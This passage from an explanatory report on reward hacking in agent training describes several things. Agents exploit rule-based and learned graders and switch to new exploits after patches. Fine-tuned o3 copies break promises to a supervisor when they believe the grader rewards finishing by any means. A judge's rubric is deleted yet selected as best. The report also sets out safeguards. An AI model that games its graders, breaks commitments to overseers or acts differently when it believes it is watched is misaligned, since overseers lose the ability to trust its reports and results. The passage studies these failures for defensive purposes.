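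The benchmark measures how the finished models behave, not how they earned rewards in training, so it doesn't show that R1-Zero exploited DeepSeek's rules during training. It also includes no matching model trained on learned scores. Two Claude models used no exploits on the standard tasks and few on harder versions (1.8% and 1.2%), which suggests that developers can keep the rate low.

Rules may be easier to repair than learned judges. When Thaman restricted file access, protected the grading code and made the checks stricter, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, averaged over all models, and the success rate barely changed. Lyu and colleagues patched their judges by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, but in every run the agent exploited another pattern. In two of these runs, they blocked the pattern that the agent had originally exploited first, which delayed exploitation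 by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

These results aren't directly comparable, because the models in Thaman's tests had never trained in the hardened environment. An agent that trained there for hundreds of steps might find new shortcuts, as the agents did with the patched judges.

### Agents that follow the grader

An agent can exploit a reward through a narrow habit without representing the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They explain in a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a model can have either tendency without the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering its grader, and a reward-seeker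 may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to get a high score acts like one trying to do the task well whenever the grader rewards good work. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second learned that its grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership preferred finishing tasks by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool before facing a task that required it.

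With a late version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. This evidence comes from one company's training run and doesn't compare learned rewards with rule-based ones. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, using versions from before and after training with checkable rewards, and did not find it.

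Training on many kinds of task may encourage reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues describe a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis.

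Training on a wider variety of tasks gives a general strategy an advantage over each trick that works on only one task. Suppose a training run makes 100,000 attempts, and one such trick appears in 1% of attempts at its task. The trick earns 1,000 rewards if the run consists of that task alone, but only 10 if the run is divided equally among 100 tasks. A strategy that works on every task and appears in 0.1% of attempts earns 100 rewards in both cases.

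Scoring an agent's written reasoning carries a related risk. The agent may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful to people overseeing the agent.

### Matching safeguards to failures

Averaging several judgements reduces random error but not bias. Zhao and colleagues averaged three votes per turn, and their agent still exploited the process reward.

Tying the reward to outcomes protects against a score that rises while success falls, but the outcome needs enough weight. In the video-editing experiment, giving the outcome advantage twice the weight of the process advantage was not enough. Crediting good work only in successful attempts is a stronger protection, though it gives no credit for good work in attempts that narrowly fail. Tying the reward to outcomes doesn't help if the outcome check itself is faulty.

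Decaying the weight on a learned score suits a score that is useful early in training but harmful later. It does not help if the score misleads the agent from the start. Decay also removes the learned signal from groups in which every attempt fails, so the agent needs to succeed fairly often by the time the weight reaches zero.

Retraining the reward model on the agent's latest trajectories, as iStar does, addresses errors on kinds of attempts missing from its original data. The method depends on labels that the agent hasn't learned to manipulate. Developers could label new trajectories for SWE-RM by running tests. For Agent-RRM, they would presumably use GPT-OSS-120B again, and the retrained model would inherit any weakness of that judge. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

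Held-out checks, which are measurements that play no part in the reward, reveal exploitation but don't prevent it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which a language model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the software kept whichever version came closest to reference ratings based on human scores. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software substituted a 3 for every rating. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software chose the broken instructions as the best version.

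That was a search over prompts, not reinforcement learning, but the lesson about measurement applies to both. Wahi recommends mechanical checks that can overrule a judge's approval, test cases the optimiser never sees, and "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Checking whether the judge's output was readable would have stopped the broken instructions.

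Held-out checks are less effective against reward-seeking, because an agent that suspects it is being graded may pass every check and behave differently elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its grader instead of only observing the model.

Developers can do some auditing before training starts. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run, to measure how often their model produced each pattern. Such an audit can only cover flaws that developers already know to look for, and for an agent each sample is a whole trajectory.
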